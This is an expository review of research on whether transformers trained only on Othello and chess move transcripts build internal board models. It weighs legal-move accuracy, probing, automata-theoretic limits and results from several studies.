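# Legal-move accuracy and playing strength as evidence that game-trained transformers model the board

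## The games, the models and the inference in question

Othello and chess are two-player board games with short, exact rules. Players can record a game of either as a transcript, a list of moves with no picture or description of the board. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, takes a sequence of symbols and computes a probability for each symbol that could come next. Several research groups have trained transformers only on game transcripts. The resulting models almost always predict legal moves, and some play well.

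Researchers disagree about what this behaviour shows. Some think a network that keeps producing legal moves must be tracking the board. Others think lists of moves contain enough regularities for a network to produce legal moves most of the time without anything that amounts to a model of the board. Games are useful for studying this question because anyone can compute the true position after every move, which is rarely possible for the situations that ordinary text describes.

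### When a move is legal

Othello players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must place a disc on an empty square so that a straight, unbroken row of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The player then flips every disc in each row the move encloses. A player forfeits the turn if no such square exists and must otherwise move.

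In the federation's sample game, Black opens on C4 and White answers on C3, so the transcript begins C4, C3. Black's disc encloses the white disc on D4, between C4 and E4, and turns it black. White's disc then encloses D4 along the diagonal from C3 to E5 and turns it white again. The disc on D4 has flipped twice, but D4 will never appear in the transcript, because the centre squares are filled from the start and nobody can play there.

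The colour of that one disc changes which moves Black can make next. With D4 white, Black's legal moves are C2, D3, E6 and F5. Someone who followed the game but missed the second flip would mistakenly think that D3 was illegal and that B2 and F6 were legal.

Chess has six kinds of piece, each with its own way of moving. Under Article 3 of the official laws, set by the international chess federation (FIDE, 2022), a piece cannot move to a square occupied by a piece of its own colour, and a piece that lands on an opposing piece captures it. Bishops, rooks and queens cannot jump over other pieces. Players cannot make a move that leaves their own king open to capture.

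Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, wrote each move as a starting square followed by a destination square. In this notation e2e4 means that whatever stood on e2 now stands on e4. The piece goes unmentioned, and so does any capture. The one exception is a pawn that reaches the far end of the board, where a letter gives the piece it becomes, as in a7a8q. (Players normally write a move such as f1b5 as Bb5, which gives the piece but leaves open which of the two bishops moved. That ambiguity is why Toshniwal and colleagues avoided the usual notation.)

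Their worked example is the transcript e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, with White to move. The bishop on f1 has not moved, and White's first move cleared its diagonal, so it can legally go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. The knight that moved from g1 to f3 can go to d2, g1, h4, g5 or e5. A model that predicted f1g1 would be treating the bishop as some other piece, and one that predicted f1g2 would have failed to track the pawn on g2.

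Squares far from the moving piece can matter as well. Suppose the game continues f1b5 d7d6 e1g1. The last move is castling, which also moves a rook from h1 to f1, although the notation gives only the king's squares. One turn earlier, Black's knight could legally have captured a pawn with c6d4. Now that capture is illegal because Black's pawn has left d7 and only the knight stands between White's bishop on b5 and Black's king on e8.

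### How the models learn, and how researchers score them

Game models learn by next-token prediction, without being given the rules of the game. A token is one unit of the model's vocabulary. The network receives the tokens of a game up to some point and computes a probability for every possible next token. Training then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

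In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT with a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square outside the four centre squares. The tokens are bare index numbers, such as 4 for A4 and 58 for H6. Nothing in the input shows that C4 and D4 are neighbours, or that discs have colours. The vocabulary also has no token for a forfeited turn, so the number of moves does not always show whose turn it is. The chess vocabulary of Toshniwal and colleagues has 77 tokens, 64 of them squares. A chess move therefore takes two predictions, one for the starting square and one for the destination, and a third when a pawn promotes.

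The option with the highest probability is the model's top-1 prediction, and a model that always plays it follows greedy decoding. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, write M(a|s) for the probability that a model gives to move a after the history s. Greedy decoding then picks

m(s) = argmax over a of M(a|s).

Legal-move accuracy (also called top-1 legality) is the share of tested histories s for which m(s) belongs to W(s), the set of moves that are legal after s.

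This score is lenient. In the chess example, the player went on to play f1b5, but a model that predicts f1c4 is still scored as correct because that move is also legal. The score also ignores everything below the top prediction, so a model could put 60% of its probability on one legal move, spread the other 40% over illegal ones, and score perfectly. Results also depend on how the test is set up. Toshniwal and colleagues supplied the starting square and asked only for the destination, so the model didn't have to find a piece that could move.

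The training games are either curated games, played by people or engines trying to win, or random games, made up of legal moves chosen by chance. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on curated games, drawn from a pool of about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million random games. The choice affects what a network can learn about the rules, because terrible but legal moves are common in random games and very rare in curated ones. Illegal moves occur in neither, so next-token prediction on curated games gives a network almost no reason to distinguish illegal moves from terrible legal ones.

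Researchers usually test on typical games, which come from the same source as the training data but were held out of training. A high score on these games measures accuracy only on the kinds of position that source tends to produce. If the source is championship games, the test leaves out most of the positions the rules allow.

### Three claims behind one phrase

Researchers who write that a network "has" a model of the board may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

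1. The board can be read from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction.
2. The network uses that information to choose its moves.
3. The network behaves correctly after every legal history.

Researchers test whether the board can be read from a network's activations by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the contents of each square from them. Li and colleagues' best probe got 98.3% of squares right on the Othello-GPT trained on random games. The same kind of probe got roughly three quarters right on a network with random weights, because some trace of the moves survives even there, so the probe's accuracy is informative only in comparison with this baseline. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended this work to seven language models and concluded that all of them induce the layout of the board.

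A probe can decode the board from a network's activations even if that information has no effect on the network's output. To test whether an Othello model used the information, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe decoded a changed square, for example a black disc on E6 where there had been a white one. They then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. This is good evidence that this one model used the information, but the result may not hold for others. Balogh and Jelasity found little sign that the boards they decoded from most of their chess models influenced the next move.

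To say that a model behaves correctly after every legal sequence of moves is to describe only its output. Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if the move it chooses is always legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, set a stricter standard, under which the model must allow every legal continuation and no others. A network could use a board to choose its moves and still be unsound if the board it computes is sometimes wrong.

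"Board model" is best used to mean information about which piece stands on which square that the network also uses to choose its moves. It is not enough that the information can be read from the network, and requiring the model to be sound would be a stricter definition.

### The argument from legal moves

Put in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. On games it has not seen, the model's predicted move is nearly always legal.
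2. Whether a move is legal depends on the whole board, which the transcript does not show.
3. So the model tracks the board.

Few people dispute that these models predict mostly legal moves in games they haven't seen. When Li and colleagues trained and tested Othello-GPT on random games, its top prediction was legal 99.99% of the time. The chess models that Balogh and Jelasity trained on their largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

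A model can often produce a legal move without representing the whole board correctly. This conflicts with the strong claim by Toshniwal and colleagues that, to produce a valid move, a model has to work out whose turn it is, represent the locations of all the pieces, select one that can move, and move it legally. Listing every legal move would require checking most of the board, but a top-1 test asks for only one. After C4, C3 in Othello, for example, C2, E6 and F5 are legal whichever colour the disc on D4 is. A model that missed C3's flip of D4 could play any of them and still pass. An error in the model's board can lower the score only when the legality of its top-ranked move depends on the square it has wrong.

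The conclusion is also an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on the case against other explanations. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, similarly counts successful prediction as understanding when it comes from an internal model of real regularities, and not from luck, memorisation or blind interpolation. Thousands of test positions rule out luck, but three other explanations remain.

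The crudest alternative explanation for legal moves is that the network memorised its training games. It could then replay them, and its moves would be legal because the originals were. Testing on held-back games is the obvious check, but it is incomplete because many games share openings and different move orders can lead to the same position. The number of possible games is much stronger evidence against memorisation. The tree of possible Othello games is far too large for any network to store, and most games diverge from every game in the training data after a modest number of moves.

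Local rules of thumb are harder to exclude. For example, a network might predict that e1g1 is legal once g1f3 and a move of the bishop from f1 have appeared, provided nothing has moved from e1 or h1. This rule works nearly every time in ordinary games, but it fails when an opposing piece attacks f1, because the king may not cross an attacked square. A network with thousands of such rules, each covering cases that others miss, could score above 99% on typical games and fail on unusual ones. Freeborn suspects that the competence of present networks generally has this form, spread over fragments that are each reliable in their own region, and counts it as a fractured kind of understanding. A network might also use such rules to compute the board itself, in which case it would have both rules of thumb and a board model, though an unreliable one.

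The remaining possibility is that the model represents only as much of the board as it needs for the next move. At the start of a chess game, for example, White has twenty legal moves, all by pawns and knights, because the other six pieces are blocked. A model with no information about which piece stands on a1, c1, d1, e1, f1 or h1 could still give all twenty moves and no others. The missing information would not reduce its legal-move accuracy until a pawn or a knight moved out of the way.

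Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, report evidence that Othello models do something of this sort. They adapted trained models to many small artificial tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board, then tested how the models extrapolated to new positions. A model that organised its knowledge by board should give the same answer for two move histories that end in the same board, and should usually give different answers for different boards across the tasks. The models' extrapolations followed the set of legal next moves more closely than the board itself. Of the three rival explanations, this one is the closest to saying that the network models the board, since such a network does carry real information about the position. But even a perfect score on next moves would not show how much of the board that information covers.

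## What correct next moves can prove in theory

Vafa and colleagues (2024) proved that a model has fully recovered the rules of a game if its next-move predictions are exactly right after every possible history. Nobody can test every history, though, and the guarantee mostly disappears if the predictions are even occasionally wrong.

### A game as an automaton

The proof treats a game as a deterministic finite automaton, an abstract machine with finite sets of states and tokens. A transition function δ gives the next state for each state and token. Every illegal token leads to a single reject state, which the machine can never leave. A sequence of moves is valid if it never reaches the reject state.

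In Othello, a state is an arrangement of discs plus the player to move. A chess state also includes other information, such as castling rights. In the sequence g1f3 g8f6 h1g1 f6g8 g1h1 g8f6 f3g1 f6g8, both sides shuffle a knight and White also moves a rook out and back. Every piece ends where it started, but the state differs from that of a new game because White has moved the rook and can no longer castle on that side.

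Let L(q) be the set of all valid continuations from state q, of any length, and let Lm(s) be the set of continuations that the model generates with positive probability after history s. The model recovers the game if Lm(s) = L(q) for every state q and every history s that leads to q. By Proposition 2.3 of the paper, this condition on whole continuations is equivalent to a condition on next tokens. A model recovers the game if and only if, after every valid history, it gives positive probability to each legal next token and none to any illegal one.

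A model that can generate exactly the valid continuations also gives positive probability to exactly the legal next tokens, because a single token is a continuation of length one. To prove the converse, take any continuation a1, a2, ..., ak. It is valid exactly when each token is legal after the ones before it, and the model can generate it exactly when each token has positive probability after the ones before it. If the model gives positive probability to exactly the legal tokens at every step, these two conditions are equivalent.

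No ordinary transformer literally meets this condition, because it gives every token at least a tiny probability. Vafa and colleagues therefore counted a token as accepted only if its probability exceeded a cut-off, usually 0.01. Balogh and Jelasity object that any cut-off is ad hoc.

Even the exact version concerns only outputs, so it doesn't exclude a network that works out only as much of the board as each next move requires. An outsider could reconstruct the state of the game by feeding such a network many different continuations, but that would take many runs, and the proposition doesn't show that the network computes the whole board in any one of them.

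### Why a near-perfect score can mean little

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game, cumulative Connect-4, to show what goes wrong when predictions are only nearly correct. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with 7 columns and n rows until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only rule is that nobody can play in a full column, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

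Now take a model that gives each column a probability of 1/7 whatever has happened so far. It has no information about the board. With 1,000 rows, it is nevertheless right in more than 99% of states. A column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, and only one of those 1,001 values makes it full. The share of states with no full column is therefore

(1000/1001)^7 ≈ 99.3%,

and in all of these states the seven moves the model allows are exactly the seven legal moves. A top-1 test is easier still. A model that always plays column 1 makes a legal move in 99.9% of states.

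With 6 rows instead of 1,000, the uniform model allows exactly the legal moves in only (6/7)^7, or about 34%, of states, and always playing column 1 is legal in 86%. The models have not changed, but the game now restricts the next move more often. Legal-move accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well a model that does not track the board would do in the same game.

In Othello and chess, it is harder to produce legal moves without tracking the board than in the earlier example. Othello players can't use the same square twice, for instance, so any fixed answer soon becomes illegal. The earlier example gives no reason to think that Othello or chess models work without a board. But it shows that a model can score above 99% while knowing nothing about the board, so any reason to think that a high-scoring model represents the board has to come from the game itself.

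### Telling two positions apart

The general principle behind the example is the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. Call two histories equivalent if every continuation that is valid after one is also valid after the other. By the theorem, a finite automaton can recognise the valid sequences exactly when the histories fall into a finite number of equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class. So for any two states of that automaton, at least one continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other, though that continuation may be long.

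This way of defining states also limits what legal moves can reveal. Once an Othello board is full, the colours of the discs decide who has won, but no legal moves remain whatever the colours are. All full boards are therefore the same state, and no test of legal moves can show whether a model has the final colours right.

Suppose that in Cumulative Connect-4 with 6 rows, column 1 holds 4 discs on board A and 5 on board B, and the other columns are empty on both. All seven columns are legal next moves on either board. All 49 possible two-move sequences are valid from A, but only 48 are valid from B, because column 1 has room for one more disc and can't be played twice. A model that confused A with B would still get every legal next move right on these boards, and would misjudge only that one two-move sequence.

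Vafa and colleagues give names to the two kinds of continuation. The Myhill-Nerode interior of two states is the set of continuations that are valid from both:

interior(q1, q2) = L(q1) ∩ L(q2).

The boundary between states q1 and q2 consists of the shortest continuations that separate them. A sequence a1...ak belongs to boundary(q1, q2) if it is valid from q1 but not from q2, and every shorter prefix lies in the interior.

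On the small boards, the boundary from A to B contains every sequence that ends by placing its second disc in column 1. One such sequence has two moves, 12 have three (such as columns 1, 3, 1), and 108 have four. The boundary from B to A is empty, because any sequence that fits on B, the fuller board, also fits on A. Interiors can be very large. For one pair of boards that Vafa and colleagues illustrate, the shortest separating sequence has 4 moves, but about 8.8 × 10^27 sequences of 29 moves do not separate them.

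The same distances exist in the real games. After C4, C3 in Othello, a single move can reveal an error about the disc on D4. The chess position with the returned rook is much harder to tell from a new game. White has to move a pawn, a knight and a bishop before castling, so the shortest separating continuation is seven moves long, counting both players. One example is e2e4 a7a6 g1f3 a6a5 f1e2 a5a4 e1g1.

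A model that treats two different states as the same makes no mistake until play reaches a point where a move is legal from one but not the other. A next-move test contains few such moments if the two states share many continuations. Looking further ahead can expose errors that a next-move test misses, as Vafa and colleagues found with a transformer trained on random routes through Manhattan. They checked whether it allowed the same continuations after two routes that led to the same state. It scored 100% when they looked one turn ahead and 50% when they looked at longer continuations. They applied similar tests to Othello, where a model trained on championship games did very badly despite its almost perfect legal-move accuracy.

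### Soundness and completeness

Full recovery combines two properties that are better kept apart. Balogh and Jelasity define soundness for a model M together with a decoding policy m, the rule that picks a move from the model's probabilities. The pair is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every valid history s with at least one legal continuation.

Completeness, which they describe only informally, is the ability to generate every valid sequence.

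Because soundness depends on the decoding policy, the same network can be sound under greedy decoding and unsound when it samples moves from its probabilities. A single illegal move after a valid history disproves soundness, but testing alone cannot prove it, however many legal moves the network makes. Balogh and Jelasity therefore used opponents that steer a game towards an error, and found counterexamples for every chess model they trained.

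A player can also be sound without tracking the whole board. Whenever two histories have a legal move in common, a sound player can give that same move after both. In cumulative Connect-4, for example, the policy "play the leftmost column that has room" is sound, and a model can follow it without knowing how many discs lie to the right of the column it plays.

One reason not to expect completeness is a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold. Balogh and Jelasity cite it for the claim that no one can learn a sound and complete model from examples alone, even for the class of languages that finite automata recognise. They contrast this with a 2024 result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, which shows that sound generation is possible given reasonable assumptions. But Gold's result only rules out a single learner that succeeds on every language in the class, so the rules of Othello in particular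 may still be learnable.

Curated games contain little information that distinguishes terrible moves from illegal ones. The training loss is lowest when M(a|s), the probability the network gives to move a after history s, equals the frequency with which a follows s in the source of the games. A legal move that strong players never make therefore has an ideal probability of zero, and a network that fits strong play more closely will be less complete, meaning that it allows fewer of the legal moves. Its failure to allow terrible moves is no evidence that it lacks a board model, just as a grandmaster's never giving away a queen is no evidence that the grandmaster doesn't know the move is legal.

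Random games don't have this problem. If the generator picks uniformly among the legal moves, the ideal prediction gives them all equal probability. With the 0.01 cut-off, Balogh and Jelasity found, as expected, that models trained on random games came closer to the true set of legal moves than models trained on curated games. They also trained some models to spread their probability evenly over the legal moves, even on curated games. This removes the bias towards good moves but puts the rules into the training targets, so those models are poor evidence of what a network can learn from transcripts alone.

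### From single moves to whole games

A small error rate per move adds up over a game. The next-token model that Balogh and Jelasity trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess made legal moves 99.85% of the time on unseen games. If errors were independent, the chance of getting through 40 of its own moves without an illegal one would be

0.9985^40 ≈ 94%.

At the higher legal-move accuracy, about one game in seventeen would contain an illegal move. A next-token model trained on half a million high-quality games had an accuracy of 96.4%, which sounds close, but about 77% of such games would contain an illegal move.

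Errors aren't independent, because the same difficult pin or blocked pawn can persist for several moves, and a model that mishandles it once is likely to do so again. The 94% still holds as a minimum. At an error rate of 0.15%, the expected number of illegal moves in 40 is 0.06, so at most 6% of games can contain one, however the errors are distributed, and fewer do if the errors cluster.

The estimate can be badly wrong if it uses the average rate where that rate no longer applies. The 99.85% comes from histories that people produced, and a model may face quite different ones in play. Balogh and Jelasity found that their strongest-looking models failed more often after random openings. Many models also became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the longest length in the training data. Such a model's chance of an error depends on how long the game has lasted, even if the position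 is no harder.

When the Lichess model played on by itself from ten familiar opening moves, it broke down in 42.7% of runs. That count includes games in which the model wrongly predicted that play was over, so it need not contradict the arithmetic. In a closely related test, the researchers let the model choose moves for both sides and replaced any illegal move by White. About 3% of games then ended with an illegal move by Black, and about 21% with a wrong prediction that play was over. In familiar positions, then, illegal moves were roughly as frequent as the per-move figure would imply. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that models trained on large curated datasets look sound partly because their own choices keep games close to the training data.

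### What skilled play can prove

Playing well requires finer distinctions between positions than playing legally does. A strong player can treat two positions alike only if they share a good move, and most positions have far fewer good moves than legal ones. This raises the question of whether playing above some level of skill requires a model of the world.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem of this kind. Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition function P(s'|s,a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach s, then take action a and arrive at s'", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in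 its longest sequence.

The agent receives a goal along with the history and then chooses an action. It counts as competent, with failure rate δ, if for every goal up to depth n its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. From the choices of any such agent, the theorem provides a way to estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

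For a transition with probability one half and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is about 0.07 at depth 101. At depth 2 it is about 0.75, which is useless.

The method in effect offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose that action a in state s leads to s' with a probability of 0.7, which the researcher doesn't know. The agent's goal is to return to s ten times, take action a each time, and achieve one of two results, either "at most r arrivals at s'" or "more than r". Its first action commits it to one of them. With r = 6, the chance of at most 6 arrivals is about 35%, so an optimal agent chooses "more than r". With r = 7, the chance of at most 7 is about 62%, so it chooses "at most r". The researcher can estimate the hidden probability from this switch at 7 out of 10. An agent with a positive failure rate may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

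The proof only works because the agent accepts many different goals. An example in Cifuentes (2026), *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows why one goal is not enough. An agent on a row of five positions can try to step left or right. A step left succeeds with probability pL and a step right with probability pR, and a failed step leaves the agent where it was. From either end, a successful step outwards returns the agent to the middle. If the only goal is to reach the middle eventually, an agent that keeps heading there will succeed whatever the two probabilities are, so its success is no evidence of what they are. A different goal is to reach either end and then return to the middle on the very next step. The best direction now depends on which probability is larger, but neither value can be worked out from the agent's choice.

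A chess or Othello network is much like the agent with one goal, because it takes a transcript and produces the next move, with no input for a goal. If it was trained on strong play, its moves show at most which options are good for winning, and the same move could be best in many different board positions. A network that could also play on request to lose, to exchange queens or to bring a knight to a chosen square would come closer to what the theorem requires.

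The requirement that every state be reachable from every other also fails. Discs never leave an Othello board, so no position can occur twice in one game, and in chess nobody can undo a capture or a pawn move. Treating a series of games as one long environment could get round this, but the agent would still have to pursue a goal set at the start by returning to a chosen position repeatedly over many games, and game-trained networks don't do anything like that.

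Other assumptions are easier to relax. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided the failure rate is below one half, and to agents that can't observe the state fully. For deterministic agents, he also shows that goals with only two alternatives suffice. The agent must still succeed at many goals, and those goals refer to the true states. If they referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to model the hidden states. In the extreme case where all states look the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. In experiments on a random environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate transition probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. Competence at every goal may therefore not be necessary, but these agents also had a wide range of goals.

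Richens and colleagues also prove that their theorem does not hold for short-sighted agents. An agent can be optimal for every goal that its next action must achieve while its choices give no information about the transition probabilities. Making a legal move is a slightly different task, since it depends on which actions are available and not on where they lead, but it also ends after one step.

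Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean knowledge of how the world changes after each action. They contrast this with representations of the current state, such as the board representations that Li and colleagues looked for in Othello-GPT. They also point out that their proof shows that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Even if a game-playing network met every assumption, the theorem would not establish whether it uses a representation of the board to choose its moves.

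## Legal-move accuracy on games the model has not seen

Researchers have measured legal-move accuracy on held-out games in chess and Othello, and the scores are high when the training set is large enough. But a reader can't tell from a single percentage which positions the model gets wrong or how well it could do without tracking the board.

### Naming a chess piece's destination

Toshniwal and colleagues started with a public collection of about 2.9 million good-quality chess games. They removed duplicates and very short or very long games, then drew training sets of 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games from the rest. Their main network used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had 12 layers and 85 million parameters (adjustable weights). They trained it from scratch on moves alone.

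The test used 1,000 positions from other games, each reached after 51 to 100 moves, counting both players' moves. None of these move histories appeared in the training data. After each history, the researchers supplied the starting square of the piece the player moved next, and the model had to predict a destination. They left out pawns, which have few options. In a harder version, they supplied the square of a different piece, chosen at random from those that could legally move.

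| Training games | Legal destination for the piece the player moved | Legal destination for another piece | Exact destination the player chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 26.7% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 42.2% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 52.0% |

A random choice among the legal destinations would match the player's choice 19.6% of the time, so the models had learned something about good moves as well as legal ones. A larger, 24-layer network did slightly better when trained on 200,000 games (98.2% and 94.6% on the two versions) but worse when trained on 15,000.

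The kinds of error changed as the training set grew. With 15,000 games, the model moved a piece as if it were a different type in 168 of the 1,000 positions. With 200,000 games, it did so in only one. Moves that ran into another piece fell more slowly, from 48 to 10, and moves that left the player's own king open to capture fell from 40 to 12.

This pattern makes sense if some parts of the board are easier to track than others. Identifying the piece on f3 only requires tracing one piece back through the transcript to where it started. Checking whether a path is clear or a king is safe requires combining the positions of several pieces. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that their models may partly mimic the training data in these cases, without having learned a general procedure.

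About a fifth of the remaining errors came from the 3% of prompts in which the player was in check and had to move a piece other than the king. A king is in check when an opposing piece attacks it, and the player must deal with the attack immediately. Across both versions of the test, the model trained on 200,000 games left the king in check in 23 of the 59 such prompts (39%). It exposed the king to attack in about 2% of all other prompts. So a model can score 97.7% overall and still fail often in a recognisable type of position.

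The lower scores on the harder version have several possible causes. A piece picked at random often has legal moves but no sensible ones, and a model trained on real games has seen few senseless moves. Kings also made up 32% of the prompts in the harder version, compared with 13% in the easier one, and king moves more often break the rule against moving into check.

A variant of the experiment tested more directly whether a model can locate pieces on the board. In training, Toshniwal and colleagues added a letter for the type of piece to 15% of the moves. At test time, they gave the model a move history without letters, followed by a single letter such as N for knight, and the model had to name the square of a knight that could move. With 200,000 training games, it was right every time for the type of piece that the player moved next, and 99.6% of the time for other types. This is good evidence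 that the model could locate the player's own movable pieces, although the letters gave it some board information that ordinary transcripts omit.

The models also relied on much earlier moves. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited the network's attention to the 50 most recent tokens, or about 25 moves, accuracy with 50,000 training games fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. (The paper reports 95.8% with 200,000 games, but this is probably a misprint, because the whole row of results is identical to the row for another network, the Performer, and the paper's separate error counts match the Performer.) A model that tracks the board would need those older moves, because a piece can stand on the same square for most of a game.

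Later chess models mostly make legal moves, even when they have to choose which piece to move. These include a 2024 model by Adam Karvonen and the models of Balogh and Jelasity.

### Removing a quarter of the Othello games

In Othello a move is a single square, so Li and colleagues could test a whole move with one prediction. Their network had 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. They set aside a fifth of the championship games for testing, leaving about 112,000 for training, compared with 20 million random games.

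Each trained model was tested on unseen games from the same source as its training data. The top-1 error rate was 0.01% for the model trained on random games and 5.17% for the championship model, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. In 60-move games, the championship model would average about three illegal predictions per game, and the random-game model would average about one every 170 games.

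To test whether the model was recalling games from its training data, Li and colleagues built another training set of 20 million random games that excluded one of Black's four possible opening moves, removing a quarter of the tree of possible games. The model trained on this set still had an error rate of 0.02%.

Testing the model on games whose opening was missing from the training data rules out recall of whole sequences, because these games differ from every training game from the first move. But it doesn't show that the model can handle positions that were absent from training, since different openings often lead to the same position. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aimed to prevent the model from memorising its input, which consists only of moves.

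The missing opening was C5 in their labelling, which mirrors the standard board, so it is C4 in the usual coordinates. The sequences C4, C3, D3 and D3, C3, C4 both leave White with discs on C3 and E5, and Black with discs on C4, D3, D4, D5 and E4. A model that had never seen a game beginning with C4 could still have seen this position many thousands of times in games beginning with D3.

The games left out of training also follow the same rules as the rest. If a network had learned thousands of local rules of thumb from the other three openings, most of them would work just as well after the fourth. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the network did not just memorise games, but weak evidence that it does not rely on rules of thumb.

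### The effect of more training games

The random-game model trained on almost 180 times as many games as the championship model, so the gap between their error rates, 0.01% and 5.17%, does not by itself show that random games teach the rules better. Yuan and Søgaard varied the amount of data, so their results help to separate the effect of data quantity from that of game type.

The researchers trained seven language models on Li and colleagues' two collections of games: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The largest have about 7 billion parameters. Each model had two versions, one already trained on ordinary text and one not. They tested each model on held-out games from the same collection as its training games. The table gives the range of top-1 error rates for the seven models without earlier training on text.

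| Training games | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.9–49.8% | 35.6–73.6% |
| 20,000 | 4.8–17.7% | 23.7–37.8% |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6–21.2% |
| 2 million | – | 7.7–16.3% |
| Full collection | 3.6–5.7% | under 0.1% |

The full training collections contain about 113,000 championship games and 23.8 million random games. When trained on 20,000 games of either kind, every model made more errors on random games. Every model also had a higher error rate after training on 2 million random games than after training on the full championship collection. So a random game is harder to learn from than a championship game, and the near-perfect scores on random games depend on training with a very large number of them.

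One likely reason is that strong players reach a narrower range of positions, so a model needs to learn less to do well on them. If so, a championship model's 95% is weaker evidence of board tracking than the same score on random games would be.

Error rates fell from roughly 10% to under 0.1% as the training set grew from 2 million to 23.8 million random games. This might mean that the models had moved from many approximate rules to a more general procedure, but the results are too uneven to put much weight on the shape of the curve. BART's error rate, for example, rose from 14.2% to 16.3% when its training set grew from 200,000 to 2 million games. Larger datasets also usually mean more training steps, which could account for part of the improvement.

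Pretraining on text often made the models less accurate. On the full championship collection, it raised GPT-2's error rate from 5.6% to 13.6% and BART's from 4.7% to 13.7%, although T5 and Mistral improved slightly. On the full random collection, all fourteen versions had error rates below 0.1%, so Li and colleagues' main accuracy result holds across several architectures and a wide range of sizes.

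### Beyond the top prediction

Top-1 accuracy barely distinguishes good models once it approaches 100%. Li and colleagues called the top-1 score for their random-game model "almost saturated", so they scored the full set of legal moves when they edited the model's activations.

Toshniwal and colleagues used R-precision to measure how well the model predicted the full set of legal destinations. If a piece has R legal destinations, R-precision is the share of the model's R most probable destinations that are legal. For a bishop with five legal moves, the score is 80% if four of the model's top five destinations are legal. The chess model trained on 200,000 games had an R-precision of 85.6%, lower than its top-1 accuracy of 97.7%.

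Most of that gap could come from the strategy in the training games, so it doesn't show that the model lost track of the pieces. The scoring is lenient in one respect, because the researcher supplies R, the number of legal moves, and the model never has to determine it.

Sampling whole games also tests the model's lower-ranked predictions. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) generated 1,000 games with Li and colleagues' random-game model. They chose the first move of each game themselves and sampled the other 58 from the model's predicted probabilities. In 885 of the games, every move was legal.

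If errors were equally likely at every move, this would correspond to an illegal move about 0.2% of the time. That is still very low, though about twenty times the top-1 error rate, as expected when a model sometimes plays lower-ranked moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the random-game model learns to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves. The sampled games are evidence that it puts very little probability on illegal moves.

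However, Yuan and Søgaard's models made more errors when asked for two consecutive moves. Error rates on the full random collection rose from under 0.1% to between 2.8% and 6.2%, and those on the championship collection ranged from 21.9% to 37.2%. Yuan and Søgaard take this as a sign that the models struggle with longer-term planning, a weakness that single-move tests do not reveal.

The size of the jump is puzzling. When a model trained on random games makes a legal move and that move is added to the history, the new position is like those in its training games, so the error rate over two moves should be about 0.2% at most. Cao and colleagues' sampled games fit that expectation over 58 moves.

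A possible explanation is that Yuan and Søgaard's models had to choose the second move without taking the first into account. The formula in their paper is ambiguous on this point. Several first moves are usually legal, and a second move that is legal after one may be illegal after another, so choosing both at once is harder than choosing them in turn. Until it is clear how the test worked, its results are weak evidence that the models lose track of the board.

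Averages over whole games can also hide differences between stages of play. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024), Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' championship model on 1,000 random games. Its average accuracy was 95%, almost the same as on championship games, but after 15 moves only 88% of its predictions were legal. Accuracy was lowest after 10 to 30 moves.

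Rohekar and colleagues suggest that memorised patterns may be enough at the start of an Othello game, when Black has only four legal moves. The number of legal moves then tends to grow before shrinking as the board fills. In chess, by contrast, the accuracy of Toshniwal and colleagues' model on random games fell steadily as the histories grew from 10 moves to 40.

Cao and colleagues also plotted the random-game model's cumulative probability of an illegal move against the stage of the game. This probability adds up the risk from all earlier moves, so it would rise even if every stage were equally difficult. Its value of 7.1% at move 58 therefore doesn't by itself show a serious weakness late in the game.

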